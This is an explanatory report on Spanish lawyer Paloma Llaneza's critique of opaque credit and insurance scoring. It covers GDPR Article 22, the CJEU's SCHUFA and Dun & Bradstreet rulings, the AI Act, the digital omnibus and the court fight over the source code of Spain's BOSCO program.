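# Paloma Llaneza on algorithms that score, profile and decide about people

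## Who Paloma Llaneza is and what the law calls an automated decision

Paloma Llaneza is a Spanish lawyer and systems auditor who writes about what companies and public bodies do with personal data. Her central complaint is that they judge people with algorithms that outsiders cannot examine. When a bank refuses a loan or an insurer sets a price, for example, the person affected cannot find out why. European Union law addresses this mainly through Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, together with the duties to inform people in Articles 13 to 15.

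Paloma Llaneza is a lawyer, systems auditor, security consultant and chief executive of Razona Legaltech, a consultancy that specialises in digital identity, according to her profile at the Science Media Centre, which puts journalists in touch with experts. The publisher's sheet for her book *Datanomics* (2019), about how technology companies profit from personal data, also lists university teaching, contributions to the newspaper El País and work editing technical standards at the international body ISO and the European bodies CEN and ETSI. She has advised businesses on technology and IT security for more than twenty-five years, according to her author page at Planeta de Libros, so she knows these systems largely from the side of the organisations that run them.

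An auditor checks a system against a written requirement, using evidence such as logs, documentation and test results. A standards editor must word the requirement so that a stranger can tell whether a product meets it. Someone with that training is likely to ask first whether anyone outside the company could check a scoring algorithm, whereas an academic lawyer would more likely start with how to read the statute.

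### From personal data to a decision

Suppose a driver asks for a quote on an insurer's website. She types in her age, postcode, car and years of driving, and lets the insurer's app record her phone's movements for two weeks. All of this is personal data. From the movements, the software infers that she often drives after midnight and brakes hard. She never told the insurer these things. They are inferred data, meaning facts or probabilities about a person calculated from other data. Inferred data can be wrong, and hers are partly wrong because she was in a taxi on half of those nights.

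The software then combines what she typed with what it inferred and evaluates her as a driver. That is profiling, which Article 4 of the GDPR defines as the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person, for instance to predict her economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. When profiling ends in a number or a rank, it is scoring. Her score is the model's estimate of the probability that she will make a claim within a year, which is 12% but would have been 8% without the taxi rides.

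The decision comes only at this point. The insurer's pricing rule multiplies the probability by an average claim of 3,000 euros and adds a margin, so the taxi rides have raised the base price from 240 to 360 euros. Under another rule, the insurer refuses anyone who scores above 15%. The driver sees only the price or the refusal, not the steps that led to it.

The law treats these steps differently. The driver can have a wrong postcode corrected, but an inference is harder to challenge. *Decisiones automatizadas en el Reglamento General de Protección de Datos* (Lazcoz Moratinos, 2026), a Spanish monograph on Article 22, distinguishes a request to correct an inference from a request to correct the method that produced it. Our driver might get the taxi rides removed and still have no say in how heavily night driving should count. Article 22 itself applies only to the decision at the end, so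 an insurer can profile its customers without coming under it, provided no automated decision with serious effects follows. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether a score from one company already counts as a decision when another company relies on it.

### Why outsiders cannot see in

A system is opaque when outsiders cannot examine its workings. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at Berkeley, traced opacity in 2016 to secrecy, lack of technical knowledge and the complexity of the model. The distinction matters because a remedy for one cause may not fix another.

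An insurer that keeps its formula secret knows how much weight it gives to night driving. It withholds the formula because competitors might copy it or customers might learn to game it. A legal order can end this kind of opacity, and if the trade secret is genuine, the insurer can disclose the formula to a judge or an auditor alone.

Disclosure helps a driver much less if she lacks technical knowledge. If the insurer published its entire source code, she would not understand it, and neither would most judges. She needs an expert to read the code for her, or an authority to audit it for everyone.

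If a model weighs thousands of variables and their interactions, even the engineers who built it may be unable to explain in words why it returned 12% rather than 8%. They can approximate its behaviour after the fact, though the approximation may not match the real calculation, or replace it with a simpler model, which may predict less well.

Companies that want to keep an algorithm secret have an interest in saying it is too complex to explain, since nobody can order them to disclose what they do not know. But the hidden rule can be simple. Levitina (2024), in *Los seres humanos en la toma de decisiones automatizada*, describes a tool the British Home Office used to assess visa applicants, then suspended after accusations of entrenched racism, because it used nationality as a risk factor. Levitina also warns that many advanced algorithms really do work as black boxes, which makes it hard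 for people to challenge the results and for auditors to trace errors.

### Article 22, step by step

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing", expressly including profiling, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article therefore applies only when there is a decision, no human had a real part in it, and its effects are serious. Even when Article 22 doesn't apply, the rest of the GDPR still applies to the data.

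Lawyers have argued over each condition. In guidelines that Levitina summarises, the EU's data protection authorities set a demanding test for human involvement. A decision stays within Article 22 if a person merely applies the machine's result, as when a clerk clicks "approve" on every quote. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome, and should consider information besides the score.

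It is less clear whether the effects are serious enough. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. An extra 120 euros on a car policy may well not qualify. But the authorities' guidelines accept that a personalised price can qualify if it is so high that it effectively shuts somebody out of a service, and refusing drivers the insurance they are legally required to hold would be an even stronger case.

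The meaning of the word "right" is also disputed. On a minority reading, the insurer may decide automatically until the driver objects. The majority reads the paragraph as a general prohibition, so the insurer needs a legal ground before it runs the software. Levitina takes the majority view, as does Lazcoz Moratinos, who defends it at length and finds that the courts have consolidated it. The practical difference is large because people rarely object to a process they do not know about.

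The second paragraph contains three exceptions:

- **Contract.** The automated decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. Convenience is not enough. Under the authorities' guidelines, an organisation that could reach the same goal by effective and less intrusive means cannot call the automated decision necessary.
- **Law.** EU or national law authorises the decision and itself lays down suitable safeguards.
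- **Explicit consent.** The person has expressly agreed.

Under the third paragraph, an organisation that relies on contract or consent must offer safeguards. At a minimum, the person can obtain human intervention, state her point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards. The fourth paragraph is stricter about sensitive data, such as health or religion. An organisation may base an automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and in both cases only with safeguards in place.

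Human review can thus happen before or after the decision. If someone genuinely reviews the case first, the decision is no longer solely automated and the prohibition does not apply. If the decision is automated under the contract or consent exception, review comes afterwards and only when the person affected asks for it. The driver would then have to know that software priced her policy, suspect a mistake and have the patience to complain.

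Levitina doubts that human reviewers help as much as the law assumes. The GDPR sets no quality requirements for them, and they may lack training, trust the machine too much or too little, or have biases of their own. She wants organisations to set standards for their reviewers and to keep testing whether the review works. Lazcoz Moratinos concludes that the GDPR requires human intervention to be meaningful and demonstrable, and that urgent reforms are needed to make it effective. The need to demonstrate it brings the legal debate close to Llaneza's own work as an auditor. If a company cannot show how often its reviewers overturn a score, it has little evidence that they are actually reviewing the scores.

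### The duty to explain the logic

A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know the reasons for it. Articles 13, 14 and 15 therefore use the same wording to require organisations to disclose the existence of automated decisions under Article 22 and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the decisions' significance and expected consequences for the person.

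The three articles apply at different times. Article 13 covers data that the organisation collects from the person herself, and requires it to inform her when it collects the data. Article 14 covers data from elsewhere, such as a credit agency, and in most cases gives the organisation at most one month to inform her. Article 15 gives her a right of access, so she can ask for the information at any time, including after a decision has gone against her.

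That timing is behind a long argument over whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. When the insurer collects the data, it can only describe the system in general, for example by saying that driving habits affect the price. It cannot tell the driver that her midnight journeys cost her 120 euros, because it has not scored her yet. Once it has, it can tell her in an answer under Article 15. The preamble mentions an explanation of the decision reached, but a preamble guides interpretation and creates no duties of its own. It also says that access should not harm trade secrets, but that this must not lead to a refusal of all information. The Court of Justice ruled on the question in 2025.

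Another gap concerns decisions in which a human took part. The articles require information about the logic "at least" for the decisions that Article 22 covers. Lazcoz Moratinos separately examines whether anyone is entitled to it in other cases. If not, an organisation that adds a genuine reviewer escapes both the prohibition and the duty to explain, even when the score largely determined the decision.

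### What the digital omnibus would change

On 20 November 2025 the European Commission sent the member states a package of amendments to EU digital law, the "digital omnibus", which would rewrite the first two paragraphs of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a working paper from February, reproduces the Commission's wording. Under that wording, a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only if one of the three existing grounds applies, and the contract ground would be available even if a human could have taken the decision.

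EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that this moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The legal scholar Pilar Nicolás, in her prologue to Lazcoz Moratinos's book, sees a much narrower change that affects only the contract test and misses the chance to settle the article's larger problems. She has the better case on the wording, since "only" still rules out everything beyond the three grounds. But the change is still substantial for anybody who buys insurance or applies for credit. An insurer now has to explain why a clerk could not price the policy, and the Commission's text would remove that requirement.

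The member states seem to have dropped the idea early. In March 2026, EDRi welcomed a compromise text that appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22 (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, lists changes on AI training, cookies and security incident reporting but none to Article 22, though a news summary is weak evidence that the long legal text contains none.

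None of this is law yet. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that the part of the omnibus amending the AI Act, the EU's separate law on AI systems, has been in force since July. The part on data protection still needs a deal with the European Parliament, which expects to settle its own position in February 2027. As of December 2026, Article 22 reads as it did in 2018, and the Commission's version could still return in the negotiations.

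A less noticed amendment could affect opacity as much. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse access requests from people who abuse the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". An organisation might have used that clause to refuse a driver who asked for the logic behind her quote in order to dispute the price. The February compromise replaced the clause with a requirement that the organisation demonstrate abusive intention. The proposed relaxation of Article 13, meant for simple relationships such as that between a craftsman and his clients, does not cover automated decisions under Article 22.

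### What Llaneza has published

Llaneza's writing on this subject consists of *Datanomics*, a book for general readers, along with opinion pieces and short expert comments on the news, so it contains little legal detail. The Science Media Centre's list includes her reaction to the political agreement on the AI Act, an article on victims of synthetic pornography and a piece on Meta's settlement with dozens of US states. None of the listed pieces is about Article 22, and she appears to have published no systematic treatise on automated decisions. She has no known position on the contract exception, on whether Article 22 creates a right or a prohibition, or on the omnibus.

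## 2019: the case against secret scoring in Datanomics

*Datanomics* came out in February 2019, nine months after the GDPR began to apply, and is still the fullest statement of Llaneza's case. Its subtitle refers to the personal data that people give away without noticing and to what companies do with it. Scoring is only part of that subject, and her objection to secret scores follows from a broader account of how companies came to collect so much data and why they keep their models hidden.

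### From cheap storage to secret models

Llaneza begins by explaining that for decades, programmers designed systems to generate only the data a task needed, because processing capacity was scarce. A bank in 1980 might have recorded little more than a customer's balance and repayments. Once storage and processing became cheap, a bank could also keep the hour of every login and the model of every phone, in case they helped predict something. The earlier restraint had protected people by accident. Article 5 of the GDPR now requires that restraint, which it calls data minimisation, but companies can ignore a legal duty more easily than a technical limit.

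Llaneza covers the data people knowingly hand over, the data they generate in daily life, the traces they leave without realizing it, and whatever companies infer from all this. A loan applicant, for example, types in her salary, but her card payments also show where she shops and her phone has logged where she sleeps. From these a lender could infer that she has separated from her partner, which she may not have told her family. People tend to be careful about the information they type in and forget about the other data. The publisher of Llaneza's book asks readers why a police identity check in the street worries them when their phone's location trail does not.

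She also rejects the claim that the services collecting these data are free, since users give their data in exchange. She argues that competition law does not address this because it treats a dominant company as a problem only when it affects consumer prices. That fairly described much practice in 2019, although Germany's competition authority had ruled against Facebook's data collection less than two weeks before the book appeared.

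Llaneza disputes companies' claim that their data processing is neutral. She argues that people with prejudices program the systems, and that the systems learn from a society that already contains prejudice. Everyone supplies some of the training material, for instance by filling in a questionnaire or identifying an image.

Prejudice from programmers and prejudice from the data need different fixes. If a programmer writes a rule that treats gaps in employment as a warning sign, it will mark down women who stopped work to raise children, but a colleague can spot the rule and delete it. Prejudice is harder to remove from old records. If a bank charged the residents of one district higher interest for twenty years, more of them will have fallen behind on their loans. A model trained on the bank's files will then rate the district as risky, even if nobody who built the model is prejudiced against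 it.

The American mathematician Cathy O'Neil had already argued much the same in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016). Puig Gómez (2018), in *Cathy O’Neil, Armas de destrucción matemática*, explained to Spanish readers O'Neil's view that algorithms reproduce human errors and injustices and sometimes make them worse. O'Neil also complained about opacity, but Llaneza ties it closely to how the companies earn their money.

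Llaneza argues that private companies run these algorithms and that their business depends on outsiders being unable to decipher them. Google, for example, guards its search models as industrial secrets. Spain strengthened that kind of protection with its Trade Secrets Act, dated 20 February 2019, the day after the book was published. The law firm Garrigues advises businesses that the act can cover algorithms outside the scope of patents and copyright. To qualify, the information must be secret and valuable because it is secret, and its holder must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. Unlike an inventor seeking a patent, who has to publish the invention, a company that relies on trade secrecy loses its protection if it publishes, so it has a legal reason to tell people as little as possible.

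The same data feed advertising, policing, financial prediction and decisions about people's lives. The harm from a mistake varies enormously between these uses. An advertiser can make money from a model that is wrong about 95 people in 100, because those 95 just ignore the advertisement. But if a lender wrongly classes someone as a bad risk, that person may lose a flat. A lender that buys data collected for advertising may also end up accepting a level of error that is tolerable only in advertising.

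The weakest step in this argument is the inference from secrecy to unfairness. A lender's score can be fair or unfair whether or not the lender publishes it. Secrecy stops the people affected from finding out whether the score is fair, and it removes much of the pressure on the company to check. Some critics at the time wanted the algorithms that decide about people's lives to be public and open to challenge. Llaneza's argument lends support to that demand, but she isn't known to have made the demand in the book.

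There is little record of what she said between the book's publication and 2022, particularly on insurance, hiring and public bodies, so this report relies on *Datanomics* for her views in those years. The book also reached readers outside the legal field. Fundación Telefónica, the cultural foundation of Spain's largest telecoms company, included it in a reading list alongside Yuval Noah Harari's *Homo Deus*.

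### Why someone who has never defaulted can be refused credit

The publisher advertises Llaneza's book by asking how a bank can refuse credit to someone who has never failed to pay a debt, but doesn't answer the question. Part of the answer is that people who have never defaulted include both those who have repaid loans for years and those who have never borrowed, and lenders have no repayment record for the second group.

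In an article for the International Monetary Fund, Aggarwal (2021) argues that machine learning and alternative data can make credit assessments more accurate, allowing lenders to accept solvent people they had turned away for lack of records. She also sees a risk that the same methods will prolong the exclusion of disadvantaged and minority groups.

People with a perfect record have more to lose when lenders score applicants by group. According to Guerrero Ovejas (2024), in the University of Barcelona working paper *Score automatizado en la concesión de crédito*, lenders used to look mainly at credit history, salary and job stability, but can now also use correlations to sort applicants into groups. A lender may refuse someone, or charge her more, because her neighbours tend to have less money or not to repay their loans. Guerrero Ovejas doubts that such correlations can be very precise,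 because people live where they do for many reasons.

In an invented example, Ana and Berta have the same income and the same spotless repayment record, and a lender starts both at 600 points. It deducts 40 from Berta for her postcode, which leaves her with 560. The cut-off is 580, so Ana gets the loan and Berta does not.

The lender may have arrived at the 40 points without prejudice. Credit scorecards often use a scale on which a fixed number of points doubles the odds of repayment. Suppose that number is 40. Among people with this income and record, 24 repay for every one who defaults in Ana's district, but only 12 do in Berta's. Berta's odds are half of Ana's, so she loses 40 points. The cut-off of 580 corresponds to odds of about 17 to 1. The lender's arithmetic is correct, but 12 of every 13 people like Berta whom it turns away would have repaid.

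If Berta uses her right of access, she will see her income, her repayment record and her postcode, and probably her score of 560. She cannot tell from those data that she lost 40 points because of her neighbours' defaults, or what the cut-off was. She cannot see Ana's file either, because data protection law protects Ana too, so she cannot find out that an otherwise identical applicant got the loan. When *Datanomics* appeared, lawyers still disagreed about how much of the scoring method the lender would have to explain to her.

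Correcting her data would not help either, because her file is accurate. She objects to the rule that lowers her score because of her postcode. She could move house to pass, but only if someone told her that her address was the problem.

The refusal can also keep the rule in place. If the lender turns down everyone like Berta, it never sees them repay, so its records give it no reason to change the deduction. It could test the rule by lending to a few of them anyway, but that costs money, and nobody outside the company can ask whether it has done so.

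One remedy is to limit what goes into the score. *La información sobre la lógica aplicada en el credit scoring automatizado*, a Spanish article on a 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, argues that automated credit scores should rely only on data that directly reflect the person's own financial ability to fulfil the contract. Berta would then keep her 600 points until the lender recalculated. Without postcodes, the lender has to spread the extra defaults in Berta's district over all its borrowers, including Ana, but the effect on Ana would be small if the district is a small part of the lender's business.

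The opposite approach of drawing ever finer distinctions also leaves some people worse off. In the *Economist* column *The benefits of better credit-risk models will be spread unevenly*, Buttonwood (2019) called the effect of such judgments "disquieting". A model that separates Ana from Berta may well be more accurate than one that treats them alike, and Ana gets the benefit.

The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit bars lenders from using sensitive data, such as health, to assess whether a person can repay. A postcode is not sensitive data in that sense, though in a segregated city it can reveal a good deal about ethnic origin. The directive also makes a bad score matter more. As Guerrero Ovejas explains, the EU responded to the over-indebtedness exposed by the 2007 crisis by allowing lenders to grant credit only when the assessment is positive, first for mortgages and now for consumer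 loans generally. The rule is meant to protect people from debts they cannot repay, but it also gives a lender who thinks Berta is a good risk less freedom to overlook her score.

### Whether secrecy prevents copying and gaming

Lenders have a real interest in keeping a scorecard from competitors. A good one may rest on years of loan records and many failed attempts, and a rival who obtained the weights would benefit without doing that work. Explanations given to individuals can also reveal the scorecard. If it simply adds points for twenty characteristics, someone who collected a few dozen applicants' detailed explanations could work out most of it. But protection from competitors is a weak reason to hide from Berta the one deduction that lost her the loan, and no reason to keep the scorecard from an auditor bound to confidentiality.

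Whether gaming a score harms the lender depends on what the score measures. If borrowers learn that paying on time raises their score and start to pay on time, the lender loses nothing. Gaming is a problem when the signals are easy to fake. A lender that gives points for applying from an expensive phone must keep this secret, because applicants could borrow one. So secrecy is most needed where a score relies on characteristics that have little bearing on whether a person can pay, and these are also the hardest to justify to that person. Fraud detection is a better case for secrecy, since fraudsters who know the warning signs will avoid them. Berta's postcode falls between paying on time and using an expensive phone, because she could give a false address but the lender can check it against a utility bill.

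Llaneza has no known reply to either point, but her claim that secrecy is the basis of the business explains why companies defend it even where disclosure would do little harm.

### Whether human lenders are any fairer

In La Marea's interview *Los algoritmos pueden intensificar la desigualdad* (2020), the mathematician David Gómez-Ullate contrasts the branch managers who could once make exceptions with staff who merely carry out an algorithm's decision. A manager who had known Berta for ten years might have ignored her postcode. But the same freedom lets a manager refuse someone whose accent or surname he dislikes without writing down why, so human judgement can be as opaque as an algorithm protected as a trade secret.

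The best-known comparison of the two comes from the American mortgage market. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022), Bartlett, Morse, Stanton and colleagues asked whether Black and Latino borrowers paid more interest than other borrowers who posed the same risk. This is usually hard to establish because a lender may know something about a borrower that researchers do not. Bartlett and colleagues avoided the problem by studying loans on which other institutions bear most of the risk of default. For many of these loans, the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge for that risk using a grid based mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. If two borrowers in the same cell pay different rates, credit risk cannot explain the difference.

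They found that Black and Latino borrowers paid more, by over 450 million dollars a year. On loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the gap was about as large at fintech lenders, which rely heavily on algorithms, as at other lenders. On loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, the gap was smaller at fintech lenders for loans made between 2009 and 2015, and again for refinancing in 2018 and 2019. An earlier draft, from 2019, was more favourable to the algorithms. It put the overall gap on home purchase loans at 0.079 percentage points, or about 158 dollars a year on a loan of 200,000 dollars, and reported that fintech lenders discriminated about 40% less than face-to-face lenders.

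Algorithms therefore did no worse than people in this market, and sometimes did better, which weakens the case for returning to branch managers to make lending fair. But the loans are American and at least seven years old, and the figures cover only the interest that successful applicants paid, so they are weak evidence about people like Berta, who get no loan. The gap also remained when software replaced the loan officer, possibly because software can learn which customers are unlikely to shop around and charge them more without using their race.

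The researchers also measured all this without seeing any lender's formula. American law requires mortgage lenders to report applicants' race and ethnicity, and much of that information is public, so outsiders can compare results across groups. European researchers rarely have similar data, partly because the GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnic origin. For Llaneza's purposes, data on whom lenders refuse and what they charge might be more useful than the source code. Berta's postcode deduction would show up in refusals across the city, even if the lender never disclosed the 40 points.

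## 2023 to 2025: credit scores, explanations and public bodies

On 9 December 2023, the morning after EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act, Llaneza said what she expected from the law in Science Media Centre Spain's *Reactions* (2023), which also quoted three other experts. She thought businesses would have to limit AI in decisions based on personal data, including the profiling of behaviour or emotions, and analyse the risks of some models before using them. For users, she said that profiling with systems that "lack transparency and explainability" should be limited. This was probably a forecast, since she was answering a question about what might change, but it also fits the complaint she had been making since *Datanomics*.

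Explainability requires more than transparency. A lender that publishes its formula still has to give reasons that the applicant can understand and contest.

Llaneza linked the AI Act to a court ruling from the same week. She said the EU's Court of Justice had declared the German credit scoring system unlawful because it was fully automated and breached the GDPR.

### What the SCHUFA judgment decided

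The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) delivered the ruling, *OQ v Land Hessen*, on 7 December 2023. Lawyers usually call it the SCHUFA judgment, after the company that supplies German businesses with credit scores. SCHUFA assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts that the person will behave as the group has.

A lender had refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrets. It added that it only passed on information and its clients made the decisions.

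That last argument would have left OQ without an explanation. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but claimed to have made no decision, while the lender that made the decision would generally not know how the score was calculated. The CJEU prevented this by treating the calculation of the score as an automated decision in itself, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The Court reached this conclusion by examining the three conditions of Article 22. It read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability. SCHUFA's software produced that probability automatically. The effects were serious because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. So a score can fall under Article 22 even if a bank employee signs the refusal, though somebody then has to prove how much the bank relied on the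 score.

The phrase "draws strongly" comes from the German court's question. The CJEU adopted it without setting a threshold, and elsewhere described a score that plays "a determining role". Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice* raises the question of what this means in practice.

Suppose one bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants whose score falls below a certain level, and another refuses 55 after looking at their salaries and savings. The first draws strongly on the score and the second probably does not. If a bank refuses 80, it is unclear under the judgment whether the score plays that role. The same score for the same person may therefore be an automated decision at one bank and only information at another. An auditor could use the banks' refusal rates to determine which it is, but applicants do not have those figures and the credit agency may not either.

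The case then went back to the German court in Wiesbaden. Since Article 22 prohibits such scores unless an exception applies, SCHUFA needed a legal ground, and the only possible one was Paragraph 31 of Germany's data protection act. That paragraph allows scoring if the data are demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method and are not exclusively addresses. Berta's lender would have met the address condition, because it also used her income and repayment record. The Wiesbaden court doubted that the paragraph was enough, since it regulates how businesses use scores and not how agencies calculate them. SCHUFA's scoring was lawful only if the paragraph authorised it and contained the necessary safeguards, and the CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide both points.

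Llaneza's summary therefore goes too far. The Court ruled that one kind of score falls under a prohibition and left open whether German law had lifted that prohibition. It did not declare German credit scoring unlawful. Someone who read only her comment might have thought German banks had to stop using SCHUFA scores at once.

But she was right about the direction. After the judgment, a credit agency can no longer avoid Article 22 by arguing that its clients sign the contracts. The Court also agreed with the majority reading of Article 22 as a prohibition.

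Critics on the other side included Arnal (2024), who warned in *Bad news*, published by the Brussels think tank CEPS, that the ruling could severely hinder technological progress in assessing creditworthiness. The judgment does not forbid any particular technique, but the duties under Article 22 most burden agencies whose models are hard to explain, so some agencies may well stay with simpler models.

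### Whether companies can explain their models

Alongside Llaneza's comment in December 2023, Alfonso Valencia, director of life sciences at the Barcelona supercomputing centre, questioned whether all developers could comply with the agreement. He understood it to require them to assess risks, describe in detail how their systems work and list all the sources of their training data. He thought this would be relatively easy for traditional systems, such as those in banks and insurance companies, but "very difficult or impossible" for new ones like the large models behind ChatGPT.

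Valencia's objection barely applies to the cases that matter most to Llaneza, because he accepts that banks and insurers can describe their systems. SCHUFA seems to agree. According to Mondaq's *Revisiting the CJEU's ruling on CRA scoring and data retention*, it announced in May 2024 a new scoring model, planned for 2025, that would remain reliable for businesses and be easier for consumers to understand. This is a company's promise about its own product, but it suggests that SCHUFA considered the two aims compatible.

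The objection has more force if a lender gives an applicant's bank statements to a large language model and asks for a risk rating. The lender cannot read the reasons from the model, but it could run the statements again without, say, the payments to a betting site and see whether the rating changes. That would give the applicant something to contest. The result could also mislead her, because several payments may matter only in combination, and some models give different ratings for the same statements.

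Llaneza, however, said that the law should limit profiling that lacks explainability, not that companies must explain every model. If a lender cannot find out why its model rates people as it does, that is a reason not to use the model for loan decisions, so Valencia's point about impossibility supports the limit. The limit may reduce accuracy, and in her comment Llaneza did not discuss the solvent people whom a simpler scorecard would reject.

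### What an explanation must contain

The SCHUFA judgment did not settle how much a company has to explain, as the law firm Arthur Cox observed in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The CJEU answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a phone contract for 10 euros a month.

An operator refused to give a customer, CK, a contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that she could not understand her score from this and that the agency had broken the GDPR. The ruling became final and the agency told her nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused to do so.

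CK sued again, and the second court asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert listed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. An age factor, for example, might treat everyone from 25 to 34 alike. The expert said the agency should also supply a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check whether what it told her was accurate.

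The CJEU held instead that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm does not meet that standard. The Court suggested that it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Berta's lender could do this by telling her that she would have got the loan without the deduction for her postcode.

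Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. Austrian law generally excluded access to information that would endanger a business or trade secret, as datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* explains. The Court found such a general exclusion incompatible with the GDPR. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a secret must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* calls these in camera proceedings, which are held behind closed doors.

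The judgment gives individual applicants much of the explainability that Llaneza wanted, but it does less to let outsiders examine the system. CK could have used the expert's list of other people's scores to look for signs that the agency had treated her differently. With only an explanation of her own result, she has to trust that it describes the real calculation, unless an authority or a court checks.

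She also needed persistence. The Court ruled more than five years after she had won a final judgment, and most people would have tried another phone company instead. Mattassoglio (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Credit Scoring*, expects disputes between scoring companies and the people they score to become more common. If so, later applicants will at least be able to rely on the two rulings.

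### What the AI Act adds

OQ and CK both relied on the GDPR. This fits another remark in Llaneza's 2023 comment, that the AI Act dealt partly with matters existing law could already handle. The AI Act mostly adds work for companies to do before they use a system.

Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* explains that the act treats AI systems as high-risk if they evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except when they are used to detect financial fraud. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. A lender must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using such a system for credit scoring. This is close to the risk analysis that Llaneza expected.

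She was also broadly right about emotions. The act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and treats most other emotion recognition as high-risk. The high-risk list also includes pricing for life and health insurance but not for car insurance, so it doesn't cover the case of the driver whose taxi rides raised her premium.

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to credit scoring. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the digital omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Lenders will have had almost four years to prepare since the political agreement on the Act.

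Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be fully automated, so a lender cannot avoid Article 86 by adding a human reviewer. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

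The starting date of Article 86 is less clear. The act's general date of 2 August 2026 did not change, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* points out, so the article may formally apply already. But it depends on the category of high-risk systems, and the rules for credit scoring systems in that category start only in December 2027. Anyone refused a loan before then has a stronger legal basis in the GDPR.

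The 2023 consumer credit directive may help sooner. When a lender's assessment involves automated processing, the directive entitles the consumer to an explanation of the assessment and its logic, and to a review by a person. This is a much lower threshold than requiring a decision to be "based solely on" automated processing. National laws were due to apply these rules from 20 November 2026. *Tratamiento automatizado de datos en la concesión de crédito* (Arroyo Amayuelas, 2025) argues that the directive makes data protection part of consumer protection but needs the GDPR and the AI Act to complete it. An applicant or her lawyer therefore has to consult three laws to find out her rights against the lender.

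### BOSCO and the source code of the state

In her 2023 comment, Llaneza mentions the state only once, when she describes the AI Act as designed for business or state developments. She is not known to have commented on BOSCO, a Spanish government program whose source code was the subject of a seven-year dispute. The case is still a good test of her general argument because it concerns software that makes decisions about people and that outsiders could not examine.

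BOSCO determines who receives the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills. The discount is 35% for vulnerable consumers and 50% for severely vulnerable ones, according to the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the Spanish Supreme Court judgment that settled the dispute. People apply to an electricity supplier, which enters their details into the ministry's program. BOSCO checks the conditions and reports that the applicant qualifies, that she does not, or that it could not carry out the check. The supplier must follow the result. If the applicant does not qualify, BOSCO gives no reason. Spain's data protection authority concluded in November 2024 that the program makes automated decisions under Article 22.

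BOSCO is supposed to apply rules set out in a decree, so its answer in each case is either right or wrong, whereas a credit score is a prediction. The decree sets income limits that depend on household size and rise in certain circumstances, such as disability. Some groups, including large families, qualify whatever their income. BOSCO probably falls outside the AI Act, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

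Civio, a foundation that monitors public institutions, asked the ministry in September 2018 for BOSCO's technical specification, test results and source code. In February 2019, Spain's transparency council granted everything except the code, which it considered protected by intellectual property. Civio went to court, saying it had already found BOSCO refusing the discount to widows and asking large families for consent that the law did not require. It argued that only the code would show whether there were more errors.

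The state replied that it owned the copyright and that attackers could use the code to find unknown weaknesses, which might let them reach records of applicants' disabilities or of gender violence against them. It also argued that nobody needed the code to challenge a refusal, because the law sets out who qualifies and an applicant only has to prove that she meets the conditions. Two lower courts sided with the state.

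The argument about challenges works for an applicant who knows the rules and has her papers in order. But BOSCO gives no reasons, so a widow who is refused cannot tell whether it got her income or her household wrong. Even if she wins her challenge, the program may go on refusing other widows. The Tribunal Supremo made a similar point, that automation multiplies the effect of an error.

On 11 September 2025 the court ordered the state to give Civio BOSCO's code. The judges reasoned that copyright exists largely to let creators recover their investment, which matters much less when the state writes a program to carry out a public duty. They accepted that disclosure makes weaknesses more dangerous, but said this is true of any program, so the argument would justify keeping all public code secret. They added that outside scrutiny can also uncover weaknesses early, and that Spain had published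 the code of its Covid contact-tracing app. The judges found the ministry's functional description insufficient because only the code shows exactly what BOSCO does.

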